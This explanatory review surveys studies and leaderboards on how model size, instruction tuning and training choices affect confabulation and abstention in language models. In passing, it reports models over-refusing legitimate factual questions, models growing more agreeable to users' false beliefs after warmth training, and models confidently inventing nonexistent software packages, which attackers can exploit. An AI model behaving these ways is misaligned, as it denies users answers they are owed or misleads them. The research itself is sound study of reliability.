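Yeom and colleagues' figures for factual questions show that probability was a weaker warning sign of wrong answers after instruction tuning in all four Llama models and in Qwen 72B. When one correct and one wrong answer are picked at random from the Llama 8B base model, the correct answer has the higher probability 81% of the time, compared with 74% for the tuned version and 50% by chance. For Qwen 72B, the figure falls from 78% to 71%. The drop for Llama 3B is less than one point. The smaller Qwen models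 can't be compared because their base versions usually began with blank lines and answered almost nothing correctly.

The damage may be greater in larger models. Yeom and colleagues also measured the average gap between the total probability of the accepted first tokens and how often the model was right. At 1B, the gap was about 2 percentage points for both Llama versions. At 8B, it was 5 points for the base model and 8 for the tuned one. The gap is only indirect evidence about a model's confidence in its own answer, because calculating the total probability requires knowing the correct answer. Three sizes are also too few to establish a trend.

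Other researchers have looked for confident errors on facts that a model has demonstrably learned, which requires stronger evidence than a matching first token. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi et al., 2025) used small changes to prompts and found that models can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon et al., 2026) concludes that even for frontier models, the main difficulty is recalling facts rather than storing them. If that is right, some confabulations are failures of recall that more storage capacity would not fix, although a larger model might still be better at recall.

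### Changing the training but not the size

If post-training affects wrong answers independently of size, retraining a single model should change how many it gives. OpenAI's summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues also compares o4-mini with a small GPT-5 model on SimpleQA, in this case gpt-5-thinking-mini. Their accuracy was almost equal, at 24% and 22%, but o4-mini was wrong on 75% of questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 26%. OpenAI has not published either model's size, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of training. Experiments that start from one model and change only its training are better evidence.

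Even training that has nothing to do with facts can change the error rate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations to make them warmer while keeping their content. They trained five instruction-tuned models on these replies, including Llama 3.1 at 8B and 70B and GPT-4o.

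On 500 TriviaQA questions, the models' error rate rose by an average of 4.9 percentage points. In Yeom and colleagues' test, the share of questions not answered correctly was about 12 points lower for Llama 70B than for Llama 8B. The two tests use different questions and grading, but it seems a change of tone can undo a good part of the improvement from using a much larger model.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on one of them. The warm replies were shorter, but length explained little of the effect. They also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Across their tests, the cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. So the warm style, rather than retraining in general,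 seems to be responsible. The effect was larger when users said they were sad or stated a false belief along with the question.

When developers train a model on factual questions, they often let it reason before it answers and reward it if the final answer is correct. The reward also reinforces any false statements in the reasoning. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six Qwen and OLMo models this way on TriviaQA and on questions about a set of stories. They collected false statements from reasoning that had led to correct answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the false statement as one of the options.

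After training, the models chose their own earlier false statements 4.83 percentage points more often. For false statements about questions that were not used in training, the increase was only 0.17 points. When "none of the above" was the right choice, the models picked it 7.23 points less often than before. It made almost no difference whether the model had retracted the false statement later in its reasoning.

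Atmakuru and Goyal caution that choosing a false statement from a list is not the same as producing it unprompted. But they also found that the models gave these statements a higher probability after training, which makes it more likely that the errors would appear in ordinary answers. The effect has no clear relation to model size. On TriviaQA, it was between 3 and 4 points for all four Qwen3 models, from 4B to 30B.

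Other kinds of training make models abstain more often. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) studies Qwen3 models of 1.7B, 4B and 8B on problems with missing information. In one problem, the task is to find the cost of a 36-minute payphone call when the rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the initial rate is not given. The models' reasoning often mentioned that something was missing, but they then assumed a value and answered.

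All three sizes abstained more when a two-sentence prompt told them to answer if they could and abstain if the question was unanswerable. Li and Gu trained each model to behave as if it had this prompt even when it did not. The unprompted model wrote a reply, and a frozen copy with the prompt assigned its own probabilities to each next token. If S(v) is the unprompted model's probability for token v and T(v) is the prompted copy's, the quantity to reduce at each step is

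Σ S(v) × log(S(v) / T(v))

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The training consisted of ten updates, all on the payphone problem. Li and Gu then tested the models without the prompt on 744 other questions in mathematics, history and science.

| Model | Unanswerable: abstained before training | Unanswerable: abstained with prompt only | Unanswerable: abstained after training | Answerable: correct before training | Answerable: correct after training |
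|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.5% | 69.6% | 64.1% | 84.7% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.0% | 74.8% | 86.1% | 90.6% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8% | 78.7% | 85.9% | 92.1% | 89.1% |

The two larger models' abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from less than 50% to about 86%, while their scores on answerable ones fell by about 3 points. The choice of example mattered. When Li and Gu restored the missing rate in the payphone problem and trained the 4B model on that version, its abstention rate did not improve.

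The training also reversed the relationship between model size and abstention. Beforehand, the smallest model abstained on unanswerable questions most often, but ten updates later it was more than 20 points behind the other two. Tests of this family would therefore suggest that larger models are slightly worse at abstaining before the training and much better after it. The result may not carry over to factual recall, because a model can detect a missing rate from the wording of the problem but can't detect from the wording of a trivia question that it never learned the answer.

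## Questions with no true answer, and questions that invite a common falsehood

A question about something that doesn't exist has no right answer, so every model's accuracy is zero and the equation W = (1 − A) × H reduces to W = H. Any difference in wrong-answer rate between model sizes therefore has to come from how often each model answers. Knowledge can still lower the rate indirectly, because a model with more knowledge of a field is better able to recognize that a term may be made up.

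Ivgi and colleagues tested base models with prompts about invented subjects, such as a manga artist. More recent studies use invented subjects to test instruction-tuned models, with far more questions.

### Inventing 62,411 subjects

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, invented 36,901 technical terms and 25,510 named entities, such as festivals, elections and accidents. To make the terms, their software joined parts of different real words and put the results into existing phrases. For example, it combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", which replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry". To make the entities, it combined a phrase common in real names with a rarer one, as in the conference "Methods in Intelligent Human" and the accident "Delta Air train crash".

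Some of these combinations turn out to be real. Jung and Gonen searched for each one in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, and dropped any that appeared, which removed 31,001 of 109,573 candidates. They also removed some of the names built on the same pattern. A subject can be real without appearing in Dolma, so they checked a sample of 2,260 subjects in two more ways. A model with web search flagged 4.6% as real, and 6.9% had a close variant in Dolma, such as "vibration coefficients" for "vibratory coefficients". Leaving out either group barely changed the results.

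The main prompts are questions about whether the subject exists, what it means, when it happened or appeared, and where. Only the first allows for the possibility that it doesn't exist. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified each reply as an abstention or a hallucination. Replies that expressed doubt, asked for context or suggested a typo counted as abstentions, and all others counted as hallucinations. On a sample of 120 replies, Gemini's labels agreed with those of four human annotators about as well as the annotators' labels agreed with one another.

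These rates miss some confabulations, because a reply can question the subject and still make a false claim about something related. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 replies that counted as abstentions and found false or invented information in 11 of them.

### A fall with size, then a rise

To compare model sizes, Jung and Gonen used a subset of 1,060 terms and 1,200 entities. The table shows how often each tuned model answered as if the subject were real. The figure for each question type averages the rates for terms and entities, and the last column averages all eight published rates.

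| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6% | 17% | 15% | 16% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4% | 12% | 8% | 11% | 9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3% | 9% | 6% | 10% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 19% | 20% | 29% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 17% | 1% | 4% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 37% | 11% | 29% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% | 87% | 73% | 85% | 71% |

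In the Qwen3 family, the average falls at every step from 1.7B to 14B, then more than doubles at 32B. The larger Llama model also confabulates much more than the smaller one. Jung and Gonen conclude that greater capacity doesn't guarantee fewer hallucinations. There are enough questions that chance in selecting them can't explain these jumps, but each jump depends on a single large model, which may differ from the smaller ones in training as well as size.

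When asked directly whether an invented subject exists, Llama 70B does slightly better than Llama 8B, and Qwen3-32B does far better than Qwen3-1.7B. Most of the larger models' confabulations come from questions that assume the subject exists. When asked where an invented event or other entity was located, Llama 70B answered 36% of the time and Llama 8B 4%. The larger models seem more likely to accept a false premise, even one they would often reject if asked about it directly.

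Llama 70B also comes from a later release than Llama 8B, and release matters a good deal. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested the 3.1 and 3.3 versions of Llama 70B on questions generated from Wikipedia. Version 3.1 refused 52% of them and version 3.3 refused 20%. In one of the paper's tests with invented names, version 3.3 treated the name as real 67% of the time and version 3.1 did so 41% of the time. The much larger Llama 3.1 405B did so 11.5% of the time, so the larger of the two 3.1 models was much better at rejecting invented names.

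Differences between makers are larger than any difference between sizes. Gemma 3 12B confabulated on 71% of the questions, ten times the rate of Qwen3-14B, which is only slightly larger. Gemma also tended not to abstain in Pan and colleagues' SimpleQA test.

Further training in one field can also change a model's confabulation rate without changing its size. On invented medical terms, Jung and Gonen measured confabulation rates of 90% for the general Gemma 3 4B and 47% for MedGemma 4B, Google's medical version. Legal training had the opposite effect on a 7B model from Mistral. On invented legal terms, the general version confabulated 64% of the time and SaulLM, a version specialised in law, 90%.

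### Does abstaining on invented subjects carry over to real ones?

A model could do well on PhantomBench just by refusing a lot. Jung and Gonen therefore asked the same kinds of questions about real subjects that appear at least 500 times in Dolma. Most models abstained much less on these than on invented subjects, so their abstentions were at least partly selective. But Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3-8B, which were among the best at rejecting invented subjects, also tended to abstain more on the real ones.

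Bang and colleagues found the same caution in Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 83% of their Wikipedia questions. An ideal model would have refused none, since Wikipedia is almost certainly in its training data. Llama 8B's low score on invented subjects, which makes Llama 70B look so bad by comparison, is therefore partly because it refuses most questions.

Jung and Gonen also checked whether invented subjects can stand in for real but rare ones, defined as those with at most 15 matches in Dolma. They calculated abstention rates for 64 combinations of model, question type, and terms or entities. The rates for invented subjects correlated at 0.78 with those for rare subjects and at 0.31 with those for common subjects. The models also abstained in similar ways on rare and invented subjects. For common subjects, they more often accepted that the subject was real but said the requested detail didn't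 apply.

So a model that readily answers questions about invented subjects will probably do the same for obscure real ones. The correlation doesn't show how many of its answers about real subjects are wrong, because Jung and Gonen compared abstention, not accuracy. The largest open model in this comparison had only 12B parameters. A much larger model would know more of the rare subjects and could rightly answer more questions about them, so its response to invented subjects may be a poorer guide to how it handles obscure real ones.

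### Impossible programs and invented software packages

Programmers also ask for things that don't exist, sometimes without knowing it. For *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests that no model could properly fulfil as stated. Some are for something logically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. Others involve plausible but non-existent software, such as dotenv-vault-lite, supposedly a package on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. When asked for help with it, the largest model in the study, DeepSeek-V3.2, gave installation instructions, usage examples and a security tip. Such answers are dangerous because an attacker can register a package under the invented name and wait for people to install it.

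Dasu and colleagues tested 17 open models with 6.7B to 671B parameters. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 graded the responses using a note that explained why each request was impossible, and it agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138. A response that warned of the problem but wrote the code anyway still counted as a fabrication. About two-thirds of the fabrications gave no such warning, so they were worded confidently.

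| Model size | Models | Logically impossible requests | Plausible invented software | Invented JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7B | 4 | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14B to 32B | 8 | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80B and above | 5 | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Larger models rejected impossible requests much more often, but they improved less on invented software. The rank correlation between size and fabrication was −0.71 for impossible requests and −0.47 for invented software, though the second was not quite statistically significant. A likely reason is that textbooks explain why certain algorithms can't exist, while almost nobody writes that a particular package doesn't exist. To reject an invented package, a model has to detect that the name wasn't in its training data, but a real package could be missing from that data too.

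The groups also differ in age and precision. All four of the smallest models date from 2023 or 2024, and all five of the largest from 2025 or 2026. Dasu and colleagues also compressed the models up to 32B to 4 bits per parameter but ran the larger ones at full precision. Pairs from one maker avoid some of these problems, and they don't all show the same effect:

- Both gpt-oss models, which share a training recipe, fabricated on 46% of all the requests. The 120B model did slightly better than the 20B one on impossible requests (26% against 30%) and about the same on invented software (80% against 79%).
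- Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder fabricated on 69% of requests at 7B and 37% at 32B. Both models date from 2024 and both ran at 4 bits.

The gpt-oss models are also closer in size than their names suggest, if size means the number of parameters used per token. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The larger has nearly six times as many parameters in total, but uses 5.1B per token, compared with 3.6B for the smaller.

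Unlike some of the models in PhantomBench, these models hardly ever refused a reasonable request. The study gave each of the 17 models 91 solvable tasks that differed only slightly from the impossible ones, and only one of these 1,547 requests was wrongly refused. So general caution does not explain why the larger models fabricated less.

The wording of a request also affects the rate. Models fabricated code for 64% of impossible requests presented as work on internal documentation, but for 43–44% of those phrased as a learner's or a casual question. They fell for a misspelled version of a real package name 14% of the time, compared with 94% for a correctly spelled npm package that doesn't exist. Differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, while differences between models explained 15%. Even a large difference between model sizes on such a test can therefore depend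 on the mix of requests.

### TruthfulQA and popular falsehoods

Other questions do have a true answer but invite a popular false one. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 of these questions on subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories. They reasoned that a base model learns to predict what people write, including the falsehoods they repeat, and that a larger model should learn to do this better. When they asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model produced a description of a mirror, while the largest produced the superstition that you will have seven years of bad luck.

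The largest base models were generally the least truthful, and this became one of the best-known findings about model size. But an answer counted as truthful if it contained nothing false, even if it was irrelevant or just "No comment". The table separates such answers from those that were both true and informative.

| GPT-3 size | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
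| 350M | 14% | 23% | 63% |
| 1.3B | 19% | 13% | 68% |
| 6.7B | 19% | 4% | 76% |
| 175B | 18% | 2% | 80% |

From the smallest GPT-3 model to the largest, the share of true and informative answers rose by 4 points and the share of false answers rose by 17, while uninformative answers almost disappeared. As with Claude 3 on SimpleQA, the larger model gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. The smallest model gave fewer false answers mostly because it more often failed to address the question.

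The choice of questions also made the decline look steeper. Lin and colleagues tested their first questions on the 175B model and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 without testing them. On these untested questions, the average truth score, on a scale from 0 to 1, still fell from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.26 at 6.7B, but then rose slightly to 0.28 at 175B.

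Neither problem accounts for the whole result, and larger base models did seem more inclined to repeat popular falsehoods. Truthfulness also fell with size in GPT-Neo/J, a separate model family that wasn't used to choose the questions. Larger models also did worse in a multiple-choice version, where models couldn't gain by being vague. When Lin and colleagues changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better.

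### The Inverse Scaling Prize and its reversals

The TruthfulQA result raised the question of which other tasks models do worse on as they get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find such tasks, with a prize pool of $250,000. The organizers received 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes, but no second or grand prize because no entry met the criteria for either. Many of the winning entries did not sufficiently show that failure at the task would matter in the real world.

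The winning tasks have little to do with recalling obscure facts. Most test whether a model can follow an unusual instruction or ignore a misleading pattern. In one, the model has to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", as instructed, instead of "fonder". In another, it has to say what a beagle is not. McKenzie and colleagues identify four likely causes of failure:

- preferring memorised text to the instructions in the prompt
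- imitating undesirable patterns in the training data, where they also place TruthfulQA
- doing an easier task that resembles the real one
- following examples that are correct but misleading

Several of the trends reversed in a larger model. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540B parameters and used about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Performance still got steadily worse with size on only four tasks. It got worse and then better on six, and improved throughout on one. When the prompt included one worked example, performance no longer got steadily worse on those four tasks either.

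On a task that involved judging whether a bet was wise, PaLM's accuracy was 47% at 1B parameters, 20% at 8B, 45% at 62B and 88% at 540B. Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that small models guess, medium-sized models do an easier task instead (here, judging the bet by its outcome), and large models can do the intended task.

The largest model can still do poorly after a trend reverses. On the task with the altered saying, PaLM's accuracy fell from 55% at 1B to 31% at 62B and recovered only to 40% at 540B. GPT-4 did worse on it than every GPT-3 model. The 1B PaLM model trained on only 40 billion tokens, compared with 780 billion for the others, so the left-hand side of each curve reflects the amount of training data as well as model size.

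Trends can also reverse for the worse. McKenzie and colleagues found that as models grew, they first got better at copying text without obeying instructions hidden in it, then got worse. In PhantomBench's Qwen3 results, confabulation similarly fell up to 14B parameters, then rose at 32B. Neither the improvement nor the setback is a reliable guide to how a still larger model would behave.

### TruthfulQA after instruction tuning

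Instruction tuning and other changes in training soon altered the TruthfulQA result. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues report multiple-choice scores from three newer families: OpenAI's InstructGPT, an Anthropic model trained to behave as if prompted to be honest, and Google DeepMind's Gopher, a base model with more carefully filtered training data. In all three, scores rose with size among the largest models. The gains were slow, however. If InstructGPT's trend continued in a straight line, a model with 10^20 parameters would score only 48%, compared with 95% for people. Without the honesty training, the Anthropic model's scores fell as size increased, as in the earlier result.

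By 2024, more capable models tended to score higher on TruthfulQA. *Safetywashing* (2024) compares multiple-choice TruthfulQA scores with general capability across many models and finds a correlation of 0.81 for chat models and 0.70 for base models. For chat models, the correlation between these scores and training compute was 0.83. The 2021 pattern therefore no longer held overall, even among base models.

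The newer scores don't prove that larger models now repeat fewer falsehoods in general. Bang and colleagues consider TruthfulQA saturated because its questions are now in training data, and they also found that some of its reference answers are incorrect. A model may therefore score well because it was trained on the questions, and larger models memorise more of their training data.

TruthfulQA found in 2021 that larger models were less truthful, but it mostly tested models without instruction tuning, on questions partly selected to make the largest of them fail. Later models showed the opposite trend, so the 2021 result is no longer good evidence that larger models are less truthful. It is still useful evidence that larger models trained only to imitate text can be better at repeating popular errors.

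## Comparisons across many makers' models

Most size comparisons so far involve a few models from one maker. Leaderboards cover dozens of models from many makers, in far more sizes, but these models also differ in age, training data and post-training.

### AA-Omniscience at its launch

Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models for the launch of AA-Omniscience in November 2025. They compared size with performance only for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Accuracy clearly rose with size, but the conditional wrong-answer rate, H, did not consistently fall. Some small models did well on the AA-Omniscience index, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, for instance, beat models of similar or larger size. These findings come from charts, with no correlation coefficient, and none of the charts plots H against size.

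Among the closed models, accuracy is of little use for predicting H. In the table, GPT-5 is on its high reasoning setting, and the last two columns are calculated from accuracy and H.

| Model | Accuracy | H | Wrong answers, of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |

GPT-5 gave more than twice as many correct answers as Claude 4.5 Haiku and more than twice as many wrong ones. Haiku must be the one model that attempted fewer than 65% of the questions, since its correct and wrong answers add up to only 38%. Chance explains little of the difference, because the index barely changed when Jackson and colleagues repeated the test ten times for a sample of models.

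Claude 4.1 Opus, presumably the larger model, gave more correct answers and more wrong ones than Claude 4.5 Haiku. Claude 3 Opus did the same compared with Claude 3 Haiku on SimpleQA. But Claude 4.5 Haiku was released after Claude 4.1 Opus, so newer training may partly explain why it answered fewer questions.

Among the open models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1 were the most accurate. But Llama 3.1 405B scored higher on the index than the larger Kimi K2 models, which Jackson and colleagues attribute to Llama's hallucination rate (H) of 51%, one of the lowest in the test.

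Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out days later and took first place. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that its accuracy was 53%, 14 points above the previous best, and that Artificial Analysis took this as a sign that the model is very large. But its H was 88%, the same as for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash.

With the next version, the opposite happened. A later board from Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 56% and an index of 16, and Gemini 3.1 Pro an accuracy of 55% and an index of 33. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 40% of all questions to about 22%, with almost no change in accuracy. (Not every figure on that board is believable. It gave Claude 4.1 Opus an H of 0% with reasoning switched on, which would mean not one wrong answer in the whole test.)

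Google doesn't publish the sizes of its Gemini models, so a change in size could have contributed. Liquid AI does publish sizes, and its LFM2 and LFM2.5 models compared here are both 8B, so size can't explain the difference between them. According to Interfaze's *LFM2.5 8B A1B*, a copy of the model card, accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose only from 7.3% to 8.7% between the two versions, but H fell from 93% to 37%. Wrong answers fell from 86% of all questions to 33%. Because accuracy rose so little, nearly all of that fall came from answering fewer questions. Liquid AI credits the new version's better results to reasoning before answering, more pre-training and large-scale reinforcement learning.

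### Why the current board has several leaders

The current board uses version 1.1 of the test, so its figures can't be compared with those above. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an accuracy of 79% and a score of 67. The difference means that about 12% of Fable's replies were wrong. Fable didn't answer 21% of the questions correctly, so its H was about 57% (12/21). Because the published figures are rounded, its H could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

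Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest H, both at about 4%, followed by Liquid AI's much smaller LFM3-1.7B at 8%. Wrong answers therefore make up at most about 4% of all replies for each Gemini model and 8% for LFM3, whatever the models' accuracy.

Fable takes the top three places at different settings, and the third has a score of 64, so no Gemini model scores higher than that. With an H of 4%, a model with an accuracy above about 65% would score above 64. Each Gemini model therefore answers at most about 65% of the questions correctly and between 1% and 4% incorrectly.

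LFM3's accuracy is probably very low, since the larger LFM2.5 got less than 9% right on the easier version. If LFM3 gets 5% right, it gets 7.6% wrong and scores about −3. It would then give fewer wrong answers than Fable, even though it could answer almost none of the questions correctly. On an earlier Artificial Analysis board, MiniCPM5-1B, a 1B-parameter model, had the lowest H, at 1%.

How far a reader can trust an answer depends on the share of attempted answers that are right. For Fable, this share is about 79 in 91, or 87%. For LFM3, it would be about 40% if the model gets 5% of all questions right. Fable gives more wrong answers than LFM3, but each answer it gives is much more likely to be correct.

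H is also calculated on different questions for each model. Fable's H covers only the 630 or so questions out of 3,000 that it didn't get right, which are presumably among the hardest. LFM3's would cover about 2,850, including many that are easy for most other models. A strong model may have learned something relevant to nearly all the questions it misses, which could make a wrong guess more likely than for a model that has learned nothing about the subject.

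Artificial Analysis ranks models overall by a general index of ability, in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10% and 1 − H has a weight of 5%. A model that declined every question would get full marks for 1 − H and none for accuracy.

### Which parameters count as size

The board also has charts of accuracy, H and score against size. They cover only open-weight models, so Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 models are missing. Size on these charts means total parameters, a choice that can change which of two models counts as larger.

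The choice between total and active parameters (those used for any one token) matters for mixture-of-experts models such as gpt-oss, which send each token through only a few of their many blocks, called experts. Artificial Analysis' *LFM2.5-8B-A1B* lists 8.3B total parameters for that model but 1.5B active ones.

Total parameters are the more natural measure of how much a mixture-of-experts model can store, because a fact can be in any of the experts. Active parameters are closer to a measure of how much computation goes into each token. Abstention depends partly on what a model has stored and partly on how well it assesses a question, so it isn't obvious which count should matter more.

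Kimi K2 has about a trillion total parameters, more than twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B, but it uses only 32B of them for each token. Llama is a dense model, so it uses all 405B. Llama's better index therefore shows a smaller model beating a larger one only if size means total parameters.

### Abstention when the documents lack the answer

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, examined how both kinds of model size relate to abstention. Their benchmark tests systems that search documents before answering, using questions about the video game Minecraft and pages from the game's wiki as they stood on March 31, 2025. Those pages contain answers to 700 of the 1,000 questions. The other 300 ask about things the wiki documented only later, so neither the documents nor, in most cases, the model's training data should contain the answer.

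One question asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The true answer is 4, but the older pages mention only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. The models responded in three ways:

- Gemma 4 31B replied that the pages did not contain the answer.
- Qwen3-32B asserted that the armor was not a recognized item and would give 0 points.
- Llama 3.3 70B, answering without documents, gave the figure as 8.

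Only Gemma's reply counts as a correct abstention. Thakur and colleagues call Qwen's reply a premise denial, because it treats an unfamiliar subject as nonexistent. The subjects in PhantomBench really are invented, so a model that habitually denies that unfamiliar subjects exist would probably do well there but badly here.

Another language model sorted the replies, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators on 96% of a sample of 70. Across all 27 models and their settings, correct abstention averaged 17% without documents and 56% when the system searched once and gave the model five passages.

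Thakur and colleagues compared results with model size for the 20 open-weight models with documents. Accuracy on the answerable questions had a rank correlation of 0.60 with total parameters (p = 0.005). Correct abstention had a correlation of −0.24 with total parameters (p = 0.31) and 0.21 with active parameters (p = 0.37). Neither abstention correlation is statistically significant, and they have opposite signs, but 20 models are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

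Answers from memory, without documents, are more relevant to closed-book confabulation, and the same correlations can be calculated for them from each model's published scores. The correlation between total parameters and admitting ignorance is about −0.47 (p about 0.04), so larger models tended to admit ignorance less often. But it weakens to −0.37 with reasoning switched off in models that have the option, and to −0.07 with reasoning on and size measured by active parameters. Because the result depends so heavily on these choices, it is only weak evidence that larger models are worse at admitting ignorance.

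The table shows two families from the study, with reasoning switched on for Qwen3. The 30B and 235B Qwen3 models are mixtures of experts that use 3B and 22B parameters per token. The other models are dense.

| Model | Correct abstention, no documents | Correct abstention, with documents | Accuracy, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 25.7% | 56.7% | 53.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.0% | 57.7% | 62.5% |
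| Gemma 3 27B | 14.0% | 71.3% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.2% | 62.9% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.2% | 63.4% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.6% | 59.2% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 11.4% | 60.5% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.5% | 52.0% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.7% | 58.0% | 71.9% |

The largest Gemma 3 model abstained correctly more often than the smallest when given documents, but less often without them. The larger model may be better at detecting when an answer is missing from a document but no better at detecting when it is missing from its own memory. In Qwen3, correct abstention did not consistently rise or fall with size in either condition.

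Reasoning changes the rate of correct abstention much more than model size does. Without documents, Qwen3-30B correctly abstained on 49% of the unanswerable questions with reasoning off and 11% with it on. Across the 13 models that let users turn reasoning on or off, reasoning significantly lowered correct abstention without documents in eight and raised it in none. When models stopped abstaining, they mostly denied the question's premise instead.

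### A 9B model against a 24B one

*Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models, from 0.25B to 24B, on answerable and unanswerable questions without giving them any documents. The 867 answerable test questions come from TriviaQA and four other public sets, and some were reworded to be misleading. Most of the 213 unanswerable questions are about invented things. For example, one asks who received the Valewick Medal for the radio series "Hollow Protocol" in 2019. The standard prompt lets the model abstain.

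The table shows the four largest models. The wrong answers are calculated from the published counts and rates.

| Model | Answerable: correct | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 58% | 0% | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34% | 30% | 36% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 46% | 6% | 92% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 44% | 52% | 4% | 94% |

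Meng and colleagues combine the two kinds of question into one reliability score, the share of questions on which the model either answered correctly or rightly abstained. Qwen3.5-9B scored 57.0% (95% interval 54.1% to 60.0%), and the 24B Mistral model scored 54.0% (51.0% to 56.9%). The intervals overlap, so these results don't establish that the 9B model is better, but the Mistral model had no clear advantage despite having well over twice as many parameters.

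The two 8B models differ far more from each other than Qwen3.5-9B does from the 24B model. Llama 3 8B answered almost everything and was wrong on 58% of the answerable questions, while Qwen3-8B was wrong on 30%. Qwen3-8B abstained on every unanswerable question, but it also declined to answer more than a third of the answerable ones.

Llama's low abstention rate depended heavily on the prompt. The standard prompt allowed the model to abstain "only when the answer is unknown or cannot be determined". When Meng and colleagues tried a shorter prompt that opened by telling the model to answer or explicitly abstain, Llama's abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 11% to 73%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 41% to 37%. The same change made almost no difference to Qwen2.5-3B's reliability score.

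High abstention on the unanswerable questions may not show much self-knowledge either, because many of these questions look different from the answerable ones. Meng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on fragments of words from the questions. Given one question of each kind, it scored the unanswerable one higher 98% of the time. Words such as "observatory", "composer" and "festival" helped distinguish the two kinds. A language model could also abstain because of a question's style, whether or not it has the relevant knowledge.

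### When a maker's habits look like an effect of size

These comparisons are good evidence that size alone does not determine the wrong-answer rate, because some models of the same size have very different rates, such as the two 8B Liquid AI models, or Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of size itself, because a model's maker and release can have a larger effect than its size, and makers don't release the same range of sizes.

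In the DeclineCraft results with documents, correct abstention falls slightly as total parameters increase across the 20 open-weight models, but most of this trend comes from recent Qwen models. Qwen3-Next 80B and the three Qwen3.5 models (27B, 35B and 122B) abstain correctly 13% to 39% of the time, while every other model does so at least 52% of the time. These four models often deny that an unfamiliar item exists, and none of them is small. Without them, the correlation between total parameters and correct abstention shrinks from −0.24 to about −0.07.

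Differences in training could also hide a real effect of size. If larger models were better at abstaining but their makers had trained them to answer more readily, the two effects could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero. Adding models from more makers would not separate these effects unless the new models included different sizes with the same training.

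## What a few model sizes can and cannot show

Models in one maker's family differ less in training than models from different makers, but few families have more than five sizes. With so few sizes, chance alone often produces an apparent trend.

### How often chance looks like a trend

Suppose size has no effect on the wrong-answer rate, so that every ranking of k models is equally likely. There are k! possible rankings, which is k × (k − 1) × … × 1. Two of them form a perfect trend, one rising with size and one falling, so the chance of a perfect trend is 2/k!. Two sizes always form one. For longer series, the chance is:

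- one in 3 for three sizes
- one in 12 for four
- one in 60 for five
- one in 360 for six

Predicting the direction in advance can halve the chance of finding a trend by accident, but looking at more families raises it. With three families of three sizes each, at least one family will show a consistent rise or fall with size 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)³), even if size has no effect.

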